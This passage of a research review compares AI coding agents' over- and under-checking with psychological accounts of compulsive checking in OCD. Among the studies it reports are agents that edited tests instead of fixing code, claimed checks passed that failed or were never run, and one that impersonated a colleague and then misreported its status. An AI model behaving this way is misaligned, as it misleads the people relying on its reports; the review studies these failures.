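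The models in that study are far out of date, but current agents still stall, as the 22 reruns by the Sonnet agent show. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measures the delay directly. It records how many runs end within a given number of steps after the agent has the evidence it needs, whether the agent declares the task complete or hands the problem to a person. This is a better measure of stalling than the length of a run because it excludes the steps spent finding the evidence.

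Broader counts of redundancy include much besides re-planning and rechecking. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a language model judged that 61.0% of the tool calls made by a 9-billion-parameter model could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring call. The model was working on GAIA, a set of questions that require search and tool use. When training reduced the number of calls, between half and two-thirds of the reduction came from repeated calls. But some of this model's runs ended in repetition loops that continued until the harness stopped them, and those loops are text-generation faults rather than checking.

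*TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75% of the outputs returned to a coding agent overlapped with another output in the same run. That figure measures repeated text, so it can include different commands that returned the same list of changes but were run for different purposes. *LAMB* uses a stricter test and counts an action as redundant only if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and prepares no later step. It also distinguishes "re-observation", or gathering facts the agent has already observed, from failed retries and from continuing to search after finding the target.

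*Redundant or Necessary?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for detecting redundant steps in agent transcripts. A shared benchmark lets researchers compare detectors, which is useful because the figures above are based on very different definitions. However, labeling a step "redundant" does not show whether the agent was checking, planning or lost.

### Agents that check too little

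The opposite failure, checking too little, is also well documented. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave agents 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform. They examined all 249 completed runs in which the submitted code failed an independent evaluation. Three language models classified the faults in each agent's testing, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where they disagreed.

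In 73.1% of these runs, the agent's tests left out relevant conditions. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties that wrong code can also satisfy. One agent tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape.

In 28.5% of the runs, the tests shared an error with the code. For example, the model Kimi K3 got a property of a material wrong and used the same error to calculate the results its tests should expect. Its tests passed, but the code failed four of the five independent checks. Such a test can't catch the errors it shares with the code, so a pass doesn't make those errors less likely, however often the agent repeats the test.

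In 12.0% of the runs, the agent saw the warning but changed a test, or its reading of the result, instead of correcting the code. In another 6.0%, it revised the code after testing and submitted the new version without checking it. GPT-5.6 Luna did this on one task, and its revision gave a negative value for a quantity that starts at zero and can only increase. Fourteen of the 15 unchecked revisions came from a harness that required the latest program run to finish without an error, but didn't require the agent to submit the version it had run.

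These percentages cover only failed submissions, so they don't give the rate of poor testing across all runs. Other studies have found similar faults in different kinds of work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes an agent that passed all 34,212 cases in a test loop it wrote itself, then submitted with confidence. The official tests were stricter and included faulty inputs that the agent's loop had silently accepted. In *PhysCodeGym* (2026), an agent simulating the pouring of wine changed its settings after a computation aborted, but it never completed a run with the new settings, and its final result had missing frames.

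Agents also claim to have run checks that they did not run. A second paper named *AgentLens*, which draws on reviews of coding agents in production, found that agents failed to follow verification instructions in at least 10 of 32 reviews. Some agents reported that every check had passed when some had failed or the necessary tools were missing. Others ran a narrower set of tests than instructed or retried more times than allowed.

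A passing test can also mislead an agent that assumes it proves more than it does. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent's repair to a program that holds text before sending it on. The program should send the text whenever it receives a "flush" command, but the agent made it flush after every write and left the command itself broken. The official test passed because it checked only whether a flush had happened at some point. Rerunning that test would have produced another pass, while testing the command by itself exposed the fault immediately.

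Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked at whether agents use the evidence they already have. They had the model Claude read the transcripts of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

In one case in the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. It never checked who had received the message, which would have revealed the mistake. A count of repeated actions would still make this agent look overcautious.

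### Whether agents have a general drive to check

An agent with a stronger general drive to check would have a lower threshold for checking, so it would check even when an error was unlikely. It would make more unnecessary checks and skip fewer necessary ones. Such a drive cannot by itself explain an agent that often makes unnecessary checks and also often skips necessary ones.

Agents built on the same families of models both repeat checks needlessly and miss important errors, sometimes within a single run. This suggests that their checking is poorly matched to need. An agent may find it easier to repeat a command already in its context than to design a test that could prove its code wrong. It would then rerun familiar tests and miss important errors without being cautious overall.

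Hamdi and colleagues' results support this explanation. They measured how well models write code and, separately, how well they write tests that accept correct code and reject faulty code. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87.1% of attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests met both criteria. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 54.1% and 74.3%. Designing a good check seems to be a separate skill, which a model can lack even if it checks often.

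When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source, the estimated chance of succeeding in all three attempts was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone. But Astra couldn't run its code when it worked alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having an independent tester.

Repetition isn't a reliable sign of a badly conducted run. *AgentLens* compared 229 passing coding runs that it rated ideal with 122 that it rated lucky, and found redundant steps in 57.2% of the ideal runs and 24.6% of the lucky ones. Differences in run length may explain some of this gap.

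None of this rules out the psychiatric accounts, because they don't require a general drive to check. A person may go back to the stove ten times and never check the car's tyres. Distrust of one kind of memory, or a habit tied to one cue, could produce excessive checking in some situations and none in others. But such an account has to predict where the excess will appear. For agents, it should explain why they rerun tests that have already passed but leave revisions untested.

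The evidence so far comes mostly from separate studies that use different models, tasks and definitions. To settle whether missed and excessive checks reflect a shared threshold, researchers would have to count both in the same agents on the same tasks, as *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* begins to do. A shared threshold would become more plausible if agents that add more checks also skip fewer necessary ones.

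### What transcripts cannot show

A transcript shows which checks an agent made and in what order. *FeatureArc* (2026) records the strongest check in each run, the result of the last test, and whether the agent stopped after a successful check, without any verification, or after dismissing a failure. If the agent dismissed a failure as unrelated to its work, the study also records whether anything in the run supported that claim. All of this can be observed without guessing what caused the agent to stop.

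The cause of a repeated check is much harder to establish, because it may be a standing instruction that the transcript doesn't show. *PhysCodeGym* found that some versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are told to "proactively run tests, lint and do whatever you need" to make sure the task is complete. An agent that retests its work under that instruction may simply be following it. The paper did not find the same broad instruction in the versions of Claude Code it examined, so if the two agents test at different rates, their models may not be the reason.

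An agent's written reasoning may not describe what produced its action, so it doesn't remove the uncertainty about why the agent acted. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that agents acknowledged but did not act on from evidence in their context that they never mentioned. In the second case, readers can't tell from the transcript whether the evidence had no effect on the model or had an effect too weak to change the action.

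Detecting checks by their wording can also distort the count. Long and colleagues count a step as reflective only if it uses explicit language about the reasoning, such as "I should check". A model trained to write "wait" and "let me verify" will therefore appear to check more than a model that does the same calculations without comment. Many developers hide some or all of their models' reasoning, which limits this kind of study to models that expose it.

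*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) takes passages that a language model has judged wasteful, deletes them from an agent's context, and measures whether the agent's later actions or success change. The study uses Kimi K3 because that model's reasoning is fully exposed. If deleting a recheck changes nothing, the later steps probably didn't depend on it. That result is much stronger evidence of waste than the language model's judgment alone, but it doesn't show why the agent rechecked.

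To find out why an agent repeats a check, researchers have to change what comes before it. They could restore lost output, remove an instruction to test, or make an earlier result easier to find, then see whether the agent still repeats the check. To test some of the psychiatric accounts, such as memory distrust, they would also need a measure of the model's confidence that doesn't depend on what it writes.

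## Distrust of memory

According to the memory distrust account, people with OCD check again because they have little confidence in a memory that may be accurate. Checking again lowers their confidence further, so they keep checking. The account applies to an agent that reruns a passing test only if the agent discounts the result it already has and each rerun makes it trust the result less.

### The stove experiments

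Van den Hout and Kindt (2003), in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, tested whether checking can itself make people distrust their memory. Healthy volunteers used a computer mouse to operate an animated gas stove with six rings. On each trial, a volunteer turned on three of the rings, turned them off and checked that they were off. After the first trial, the volunteers said which three rings they had just checked. They also rated their confidence in that answer and how vivid and detailed their memory was.

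Half of the volunteers then did 20 more trials with the stove, using various combinations of rings. The other half did their trials with animated light bulbs. Everyone finished with one more stove trial and the same questions. In two experiments, with 39 and 40 volunteers, confidence, vividness and detail fell sharply in the stove group, while accuracy stayed the same. The light-bulb group's ratings did not fall. The first round of questions might have led the light-bulb group to expect a memory test, which could have kept its confidence artificially high. A third experiment, with 20 people in each group, left that round out, and the stove group still gave lower ratings than the light-bulb group.

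Van den Hout and Kindt explain the result by proposing that repeated checking makes the stove more familiar. People then attend more to what a familiar object means and less to how it looks. Their memories of the later checks therefore contain less visual detail, and they distrust memories that seem vague.

*Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust* (Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault, 2006) found the same pattern outside the computer task, with a working stove and a kitchen tap. In Radomsky and Alcolado's *Don't even think about checking*, 62 students learned to check a real stove by hand and by vividly imagining it with their eyes closed. Each student then did ten checks of one kind. This lowered students' confidence only in their memory of the kind of check they had repeated. If something similar happens in agents, repeatedly going over a conclusion in written reasoning need not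 weaken an agent's trust in its test results.

*The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* (Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach, 2024) extended the finding to body checking, a common symptom of eating disorders. The researchers asked 77 women without an eating disorder to inspect six parts of their bodies in a mirror and say which they had inspected last. One group then spent seven and a half minutes examining and measuring the same body parts, while the other did the same with parts of a toy truck. About 95% of all answers were correct, and neither group became significantly less accurate. Only the women who had kept checking their bodies became less certain. The researchers did not test whether feeling less certain made them want to check more.

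The drop in confidence is well established. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) combined 28 experiments and found that confidence fell about 0.89 standard deviations more after relevant checking than after irrelevant checking, a large effect. Vividness and detail fell by similar amounts. FORRT's replication-database entry *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* lists another successful replication from 2020.

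But accuracy fell too, by about 0.34 standard deviations. Most of the individual experiments were too small to detect this. The original claim that accuracy is unaffected is therefore too strong, although confidence fell much more.

The standard measure of accuracy also has a weakness. The earlier experiments compared people's answers with the instructions, so someone who checked the wrong ring could still count as remembering accurately. Van den Hout and colleagues wrote a new version of the task that recorded what people did. Between 78 and 94% of the 88 students correctly reported which objects they had been told to check, but only 41 to 46% had checked exactly those objects. Some of the volunteers' doubt about what they had done may therefore have been justified.

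The four-step explanation is less well supported than the effect. In the new task, people got faster over the first 10 to 15 trials, as expected if checking becomes automatic. Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2015) then tried to reverse the process in patients and healthy volunteers by making the objects less familiar, in *Perseveration causes automatization of checking behavior in obsessive-compulsive disorder*. Checking became less automatic, but memory confidence, vividness and detail fell as much as before. If familiarity and automatic processing caused the distrust, reducing them should have lessened it.

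### From distrust to more checking

Checking and distrust form a vicious circle only if distrust also leads to checking. The psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed such a circle in 2002. In his theory, people check when they feel responsible for preventing serious harm and can't be sure that they have removed the threat. Checking becomes worse as the harm seems more likely, more serious or more their responsibility. They check to become certain, but this makes them less confident in their memory, so they check again. *Believe in yourself*, by Alcolado and Radomsky, describes this theory and tests whether distrust leads to checking.

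Alcolado and Radomsky gave students parts of a standard memory test, then told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their real scores. Those told they had done badly reported stronger urges to check after two later memory tasks. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* (Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues, 2019) reviews a related experiment with 199 volunteers, in which undermining their confidence in their memory for planned actions also increased urges to check.

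This is good evidence that distrust can cause an urge to check. However, Alcolado and Radomsky analysed 91 students after excluding 21 whose beliefs about their memory did not match the feedback. The effect would probably have been smaller with those students included. People can also resist an urge to check, so the urge does not always lead to checking.

Healthy volunteers also lose confidence in their memory after 20 checks, so this loss can't by itself turn someone into a compulsive checker. *Phenomenological validity of an OCD memory model* (2003) suggests that the trouble begins when a patient tries to overcome distrust by checking repeatedly. The distrust may also fade when the checking stops. In *Check, check, double check* (2016), Toffolo, van den Hout and colleagues found that people's ratings of their memories fell during each session with a real stove and recovered between sessions.

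Distrust may change when people check as well as how much. In the moving-dots experiment described earlier, Baptista and colleagues found that volunteers who reported more distrust of their own minds adjusted their checking less to the difficulty of the task. The effect was small, but if it also occurs in agents, we would expect an agent that distrusts its records to check them even when there is little reason to doubt them.

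### Whether checkers also have poorer memories

If people who check compulsively remember less well, some of their doubt is reasonable. Gurrieri and colleagues conclude that people with checking symptoms tend to have intact memory but low confidence in it. Harkin and colleagues, however, cite an earlier meta-analysis that found checkers had both low confidence and measurable impairments, including in their memory for events.

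The best way to tell whether patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder are under-confident is to measure accuracy and confidence in the same people. Dar, Sarna and colleagues (2022), in *Are people with obsessive-compulsive disorder under-confident in their memory and perception?*, combined 19 studies that did so. Patients scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than healthy volunteers on performance and 0.38 lower on confidence. The researchers conclude that patients are less confident than their performance warrants.

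The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The difference between the two gaps was barely statistically significant, although the test probably understated its significance by assuming that accuracy and confidence were unrelated. More seriously, the smaller studies reported larger drops in confidence, which suggests that some studies with weaker results went unpublished. When Dar and colleagues corrected for this, the confidence gap shrank to 0.22, almost the same as the performance gap. On the corrected figures, patients as a group may be only about as unsure as their performance warrants.

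Patients who mainly check may differ from other patients. In the eight samples of such patients, the confidence gap was 0.55 before any correction, and their performance was not significantly worse than that of healthy volunteers. That fits the account, but eight samples are too few to rule out a real deficit.

Doubt might also cause poor performance. Dar and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged their own muscle tension less accurately after instructions undermined their confidence in doing so. Radomsky and Alcolado suggest that a doubtful person may remember the right stove knobs but name others. In either case, a small memory deficit would not refute the account, as long as confidence falls further than accuracy justifies.

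### The argument for agents

Applied to agents, the account has four premises:

1. The agent has a record of the earlier check.
2. It gives that record too little weight.
3. This low weight causes the next check.
4. Each check lowers the agent's confidence further.

The first premise holds for some repeated checks but not for many others. The evidence on the second is mixed, and often shows agents trusting their records too much. One experiment provides indirect evidence on the third. None of the experiments discussed here tests the fourth, and the way language models handle repeated text gives some reason to expect the opposite.

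The worked example from earlier, in which a test costs 3 to run, shows how little weight the second premise requires. Suppose that a deterministic test has passed and the result is still in the agent's context. Let q be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that this record is accurate. If the record is accurate, running the test again can't reveal anything. If the record tells the agent nothing, the rerun is worth 8, as the first run was. So by the agent's own estimate,

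value of the rerun = 8 × (1 − q).

This exceeds the penalty of 3 for a rerun only if q is below 62.5%. The agent would have to think it quite likely that a plain line of text reporting five passes was wrong or referred to something else. If the penalty for submitting an error were ten times as large, a rerun would seem worthwhile whenever q was below about 96%. When the stakes are high, a little distrust is enough to prompt a rerun, which agrees with Rachman's claim that serious potential harm makes checking worse.

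The calculation also separates distrust of memory from other doubts. An agent that worries its test is too narrow has a reason to run a different test, but not to repeat the same one. Distrust of the record is one of the few doubts that would make an identical rerun sensible from the agent's point of view.

### Records that are missing

In the opening case, the first premise is true, because the first report of five passes was still in the agent's context. In long tasks, though, the harness often replaces older history with something shorter when the context is nearly full, commonly a summary written by the model. Developers call this compaction. An agent that repeats a check because compaction removed the result is not distrusting its memory, since it is more like someone who never saw the stove than someone who saw it and doubts what they saw.

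*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a case where this happened. A small model, Qwen3.8-27B, was working in a coding harness called Pi. The user had complained that text copied from Pi with the mouse contained unwanted line breaks and spaces. The agent read Pi's code, worked out that an add-on could intercept the copying function, and decided to build one. Compaction then removed the reasoning that contained this decision. The agent built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that intercepting mouse copying was impossible.

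The researchers restarted the session many times from just before that compaction. They turned compaction off in 15 runs and used three different methods of compaction in 35 runs each:

| What the agent could see | Carried out the original plan | Re-read the main file with the copying code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 | 26 of 35 |
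| Short digest plus the most recent stretch | 12 of 35 | 30 of 35 |
| All of its visible writing, with outputs and reasoning removed | 24 of 35 | 27 of 35 |

The re-reading figures are strong evidence that losing a record can cause an agent to read a file again. But they come from a single session, and the runs with full history used a slightly different configuration of the same model to fit the longer text.

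These re-reads were also mostly useful. Of the 49 compacted runs that carried out the plan, 48 had re-read the file. Only one of the 22 runs that did not re-read it carried out the plan. More thorough runs may have been more likely to do both, but an agent that no longer has the code can hardly modify it without looking at it again. A detector that counts repeated reading would flag every run that re-read the file as wasteful.

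An agent can also take a missing record as evidence that a check never happened. In one run, the agent retrieved only part of its history and concluded from it that something it had verified earlier had "never actually been verified". A person with OCD might say the same about a locked door, but the agent's mistake came from a gap in its records rather than from distrust of a record it could read.

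Such gaps tend to grow during a long session. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the harness has to select what to keep before it is clear what the agent will need. Each later compaction also works on the output of the one before, so it can lose more information but can't restore what is already gone.

Lost records don't explain most re-reading, however. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted re-reads under several methods of compaction. Agents re-read about 10.9 times per task even with their full context. Dropping old outputs added 3.8 to 5.0 re-reads, and summaries added 2.35. Distrust of memory might explain the re-reads made with full context, but many could also come from agents re-reading after an edit or to find a place in a file.

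The smaller increase with summaries may not be a good sign. Nguyen and colleagues argue that when a summary is mostly correct, a model treats it as complete and doesn't go back to the files, even if the summary leaves out something the model needs. Their method instead deletes long outputs and lets the agent fetch them again. Kimi K2.6 solved about 61% of a set of command-line tasks with this method, compared with 59% with its full context, and the method cost less than half as much. Re-reading a file now and then can be cheaper than keeping its text in the context throughout.

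The helper agents described earlier create another kind of gap, because the main agent gets only a summary of their work. Memory files, in which an agent leaves notes for later sessions, raise a similar problem. A note that all tests pass doesn't include the test output, and someone may have changed the code since. Rerunning the tests before relying on such a note can be good practice.

### Records that the agent doubts

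Woolford and Suzuki's runs with full history are a better test of the second premise, because the agent still had everything it had learned. In six of the 15 runs, the agent questioned in its reasoning whether it could intercept the copying function, or whether doing so would be too fragile. It settled in favour of the plan every time, usually within a step or two, and never went back to the main file. In many of the compacted runs, the agent raised the same doubts and never resolved them, because it no longer had the earlier answer.

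When agents had only a summary, they often trusted it too much. In 26 of the 35 runs that used a model-written summary, the summary included the unqualified claim that the agent could not intercept the copying function, although the agent had worked out before compaction that it could. Some agents then treated this false claim as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no public way to do it. In other runs, agents did overturn a negative summary.

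In a further experiment with GPT-6.1 Terra, a larger model, the summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the function. Terra abandoned the plan in all 20 runs. Its reasoning is hidden, so we can't tell how much it relied on the summary, but the result looks much more like trusting a record too much than too little.

In 12 of the 35 summary runs, the agent doubted a particular claim in the summary and checked it, almost always the one about how Pi handled spaces at the ends of lines. At least nine of the summaries were wrong about this, and a quick test could settle it. This doubt was not memory distrust, because the record was unreliable. The agents' main failing was to check what was easy to test and accept the more important claim that they couldn't intercept the function.

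None of this rules out distrust in shorter tasks, where agents rerun tests whose results are still in the context. But what they write seldom suggests that they disbelieve the results. For example, one of the agents described earlier wrote "The test passes!" and then ran the test again.

A model can also overlook a recorded test result without distrusting it, if test results lose salience as Hu and colleagues suggest code does. To distinguish overlooking from distrust, researchers could show the agent the result again just before it chooses its next action. If the agent stops rerunning the test, it had probably overlooked the result. If it continues, the cause could be distrust, habit, or an instruction to test.

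### Whether doubt causes the next check

Even if an agent doubts a record, the doubt may not affect what it does next. To test this, researchers need to change how much an agent trusts its records and see whether its checking changes, as Alcolado and Radomsky did with people by giving them false feedback about their memory.

Woolford and Suzuki made a change of roughly this kind. Their own compaction method keeps all of the agent's visible writing and includes an instruction to check the state of the project and to "distinguish earlier claims from supporting evidence". Agents given this instruction wrote notes such as "From my earlier investigation (pre-compaction, now needs verification)". The agents were doing as instructed, and compaction had removed the evidence behind their claims, though out of context the notes sound like a patient's doubt.

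The researchers then ran another 35 sessions without the advice. If doubt about earlier claims had caused the re-reading, agents should have re-read less. They re-read the main file in 27 of the 35 sessions, just as often as before. The missing code probably mattered more than the status of the claims about it.

Without the advice, agents looked up their deleted history in 16 runs instead of 26. They could have been less doubtful, or they could have known less about what they could recover, which the advice had also explained. The experiment can't settle the third premise because it changed several things at once and concerned records that were partly missing.

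An experiment closer to the human one would leave a test result in the context, tell some agents that such records are reliable and others that they are often wrong, and count how often each group reruns the test. More reruns in the second group would show that low trust can cause checking in agents. They would not show that low trust causes the excessive checking agents do without a warning, because it is sensible to recheck a record after being told it may be wrong. Low trust could explain that checking only if agents also had it without a warning.

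### Whether checking lowers confidence

The fourth premise explains why checking persists. In people, repeated checking seems to reduce confidence, because memories of later checks are vaguer than memories of earlier ones. If an agent merely gave each result too little weight, each further check would still make it slightly more confident, and it would eventually stop.

This seems unlikely to happen in an agent's context, because the tenth report of five passing tests contains the same words as the first, and the agent can read both. A long series of similar outputs might make it harder for a model to tell which one describes the current code, much as the volunteers in the stove study had to distinguish the last set of rings from 20 earlier ones. But an agent that had lost track would be right to doubt its answer.

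Repetition can also have the opposite effect on a model. When a passage recurs in the context, language models tend to assign a higher probability to producing it again. That probability measures which words are likely to come next, not whether the code works. An agent could rate a test as more likely to pass and still become more likely to run it again, whereas in the circle Rachman describes, people check again because they have become less sure.

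Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring, after each rerun, the probability the model assigns to the recorded result being correct and the probability that it issues the test command again. Under both explanations the second probability should rise, but the first should fall only if the model distrusts its memory. Rewording the earlier commands in the context without changing their results should also weaken self-reinforcing repetition more than distrust. Asking the model how confident it is would not be enough because, as Woolford and Suzuki note, models' ability to judge their own confidence depends on the context and differs from people's.

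Checking could still lead to more checking in agents by another route. Nguyen and colleagues found that commands and their outputs made up 84% of the text in the context of the model GLM 5.1 on command-line tasks. Every long test output therefore makes the next compaction happen sooner. If that compaction deletes the result, the agent has a good reason to run the test again, which adds more output. This cycle doesn't require the agent to lose confidence in anything it can read, and developers could break it by keeping a short record of each result.

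## Doubt about whether an action worked

A person can remember washing their hands and still doubt that it worked. On this account, people with OCD repeat protective acts because they underestimate how well those acts work. An agent with the same fault would doubt that its edits had changed the code as intended, even when its tools returned good evidence that they had.

### The simulated kitchen

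The cooking simulation by Rigoux and colleagues expresses this doubt as a number. The cook's three possible actions differ in what they change and what they reveal:

| Action | Effect on the hands | What the cook learns about them | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Clean hands may become dirty | Nothing | A good dinner if they were clean, sick guests if they were dirty |
| Wash | Dirty hands may become clean | Nothing | A small cost |
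| Check | None | Whether they look clean, with some chance of error | A small cost |

This is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. "Partially observable" means that the decision-maker can't see the state directly and has to act on how probable each state is. "Decision process" means that each choice affects later ones, so the best action isn't always the one with the best immediate result.

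Nine numbers describe a kitchen, among them the chance that washing works, the chance that cooking dirties the hands, the accuracy of a check and the harm done by illness. Each number has a true value, which determines what happens, and a value the cook believes, which determines what the cook plans and how the cook interprets a check. Every cook follows the best plan given those beliefs, so a cook who washes repeatedly is acting sensibly on false beliefs.

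Let b be the cook's probability that the hands are clean, and let p be the chance, as the cook believes it, that a wash cleans dirty hands. After a wash, the hands are clean either because they were clean already or because they were dirty and the wash worked. So

new b = b + (1 − b)p.

Suppose a cook starts at b = 0.5 and wants to be 95% sure before cooking. If the cook believes p is 0.95, one wash is enough, because it raises b to 0.975. If the cook believes p is 0.5, it takes four washes, which raise b to 0.75, 0.875, 0.938 and then 0.969. The true effectiveness of washing doesn't appear in the formula. If washing really works 95% of the time, the doubtful cook's hands are 99.9% likely to be clean after two washes, but the cook still puts the chance at 87.5%.

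The doubtful cook can also check their hands. After one wash, b is 0.75. If a check is right 90% of the time and the hands look clean, b rises to 0.964 and the cook can start dinner. If a check is right only 70% of the time, the cook needs three clean results in a row. Doubt about washing can therefore lead to repeated checking, but only if each check is unreliable and gives fresh evidence.

Doubtful cooks mostly washed or mostly checked, depending on which seemed to take less effort. Cooks who did only one of the two thought it took relatively little effort.

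### Which false beliefs produced compulsions

Rigoux and colleagues picked 100 kitchens in which the best plan used all three actions and never repeated a wash or a check before cooking again. Any repetition therefore had to come from false beliefs. For each kitchen, they generated cooks with random beliefs until they had 50 who behaved compulsively and 50 who did not, for a total of 5,000 cooks in each group.

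The compulsive cooks underestimated the chance that washing works by 37 percentage points on average, while the others were off by about 4. The gap between the groups was 1.17 standard deviations, a very large effect. The groups hardly differed in their doubt about perception, with gaps of 0.05 standard deviations in how well they thought they could detect dirty hands and 0.20 for clean hands.

The groups differ in more than the single belief that the researchers conclude distinguishes them. The compulsive cooks also exaggerated the harm of illness relative to the effort of washing and checking, by 0.87 standard deviations more than the others. The researchers report this difference as not significant (p = 0.064) because they ran their tests on repeated samples of only 20 cooks per group, to stop trivial differences from looking important in such a large simulation. But a difference of 0.87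 standard deviations isn't trivial, and with 5,000 cooks in each group it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A second set of simulations, in which each cook held only one of the two mistaken beliefs, gives better evidence that the beliefs have different effects. Almost all cooks who underestimated how well washing works by more than 80 percentage points had compulsive episodes, and those with greater doubt had longer episodes. Cooks who only exaggerated the harm of illness sometimes started an episode, but they typically repeated an action once or twice. This difference makes sense because someone who fears illness but believes washing works can wash once and stop.

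The researchers deliberately defined a compulsive episode broadly, as any stretch between two turns at cooking in which the cook washed more than once or checked more than once. Checking, washing and checking again therefore counted as compulsive, although many people would call it careful. An agent that reads a function, edits it and reads it again would also qualify. The researchers studied the length and number of episodes separately, so the results on severity are more informative than the split into two groups.

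### From simulated cooks to patients

In the simulation's very simple world, doubt about whether washing worked is enough to produce behaviour that looks compulsive, but the simulation can't show that patients have this doubt or that the doubt causes their compulsions.

Some of the result also depends on the simulation's design. Washing gives the cook no feedback, so afterward the cook can rely only on the believed p, whereas real people can see and feel that the dirt has gone. The researchers also drew the cooks' beliefs from the full range of possible values, so many cooks thought washing was nearly useless. If real people are roughly right about soap but often badly wrong about danger, an exaggerated sense of danger could matter more in life than in the simulation.

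The simulated cooks also can't learn from experience, because their beliefs are fixed from the start. A real cook who had served hundreds of dinners without making anyone ill would have some reason to trust washing more. Rigoux and colleagues suggest that compulsions interfere with this learning. The compulsive cooks went straight from washing to cooking only 26% of the time, while the other cooks always did. The compulsive cooks' good dinners therefore usually followed extra washes or checks, which makes it hard to tell that one wash would have been enough. This is a plausible explanation of why the doubt persists, but a simulation with fixed beliefs doesn't test it.

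Rigoux and colleagues cite indirect evidence from a study in which patients rated events related to OCD as no more common than healthy people did, but felt more vulnerable to them. This might be because patients doubt their ability to prevent harm, though there are other reasons to feel vulnerable. A direct test would have patients play a version of the cooking task and estimate p from their choices. The model also predicts that raising the threat makes compulsive episodes more frequent but not longer. If patients' episodes also grew longer, that would count against the model.

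### Uncertainty about what happens next

*Searching for an anchor in an unpredictable world* (2020) proposes a related but broader doubt, in which people with OCD have difficulty using past events to predict both the results of their own actions and how events will unfold. It describes this as excessive uncertainty about state transitions, meaning changes from one state of the world to the next. People normally assume that a wallet they put in a bag will stay there. If the bag has a hole, knowing where the wallet was a minute ago is less useful, and it makes sense to keep checking.

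A simplified version in the cook's terms shows how this differs from doubt about washing. Let h be the believed chance that, at any step, something has happened that makes old knowledge useless, so that the cook is back to an even guess. Then, even if the cook does nothing,

new b = (1 − h)b + h × 0.5.

Suppose that b is 0.975 after a successful wash. It falls below 0.95 after six steps if h is 0.01, but after one step if h is 0.1. A cook with a high h who trusts soap completely still has to keep checking, because certainty fades quickly.

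*Doubting what you already know* (Fradkin, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) looked for this kind of uncertainty in 58 people from the general population, about 40% of whom scored above the clinical cut-off for obsessive-compulsive symptoms. On each trial of a reversal-learning task, participants saw three arrows and predicted whether a black circle would appear on the left or the right. One arrow predicted the position, and at some point a different arrow took over. The predictive arrow was always correct in one condition and correct 75% of the time in the other, where a surprise could mean either that a different arrow had taken over or that the same arrow had been wrong on that trial.

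The researchers estimated h for each person from their choices. In the 75% condition, people with more symptoms tended to have a higher h, with a correlation of 0.31. In the condition with reliable arrows, the correlation was 0.24, which was not quite significant. Symptoms didn't significantly correlate with doubt about how reliable the arrows were, or with random responding. People with more symptoms were also no more likely to stick with the old arrow after the switch. They seemed to rely too little on what they had learned.

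This support is modest, because the correlation with obsessive-compulsive symptoms fell to 0.24 and was no longer significant once the researchers took depressive symptoms into account. The circle's position also didn't depend on what participants pressed, so the task measured uncertainty about how the world changes by itself, and people who trusted their own actions completely could still do badly.

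Rigoux and colleagues see their account as narrower. They argue that the doubt that matters in OCD is about whether actions will prevent harm, and that patients are pessimistic about those actions rather than just uncertain about everything. They also think this pessimism could cause the wider uncertainty, because someone who doubts that washing works is left unsure whether their hands are clean. The arrow task provides no evidence for this last claim, since participants had no protective action to doubt.

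The two accounts predict different patterns of checking. Doubt about washing should cause checks soon after a wash. Uncertainty about transitions should also cause checks after a delay, even if the person has done nothing in the meantime.

Later experiments suggest that neither account is quite right. In *Disrupted state transition learning as a computational marker of compulsivity*, Sharp, Dolan and Eldar (2023) studied how people learn what their actions lead to. In one experiment, 174 participants pressed two keys as instructed and saw which of three pictures followed each press. Those with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms were slightly worse at learning which key usually led to which picture.

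Sharp and colleagues then analysed two other tasks to find out what kind of learning error was involved. More compulsive people changed their estimates too much after each result when the links between actions and results stayed the same, and too little when the links kept changing. They may fail to adjust how fast they learn to the situation, rather than always expecting change, which would make them learn quickly in both cases. None of the tasks tested whether people are pessimistic about preventing harm.

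In *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating*, Freeland, Suthaharan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 403 people who chose repeatedly among three decks of cards while the best deck changed. People with many obsessive-compulsive symptoms and people with high paranoia both tended to abandon a deck that had just paid out. The researchers traced the switching in paranoia to beliefs about how changeable the game was, and the switching in OCD to slow learning about which deck paid. This counts against the idea that people with OCD switch because they expect too much change, although the study relied on online questionnaires rather than clinical diagnoses.

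Patients can also be too slow to change their minds. *Perseveration and Shifting in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that unmedicated patients had trouble giving up the first rule they learned when feedback was reliable. When feedback was sometimes misleading, both medicated and unmedicated patients were too quick to leave the better option. Transition uncertainty alone explains the second result more easily than the first.

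### When an agent should doubt its edits
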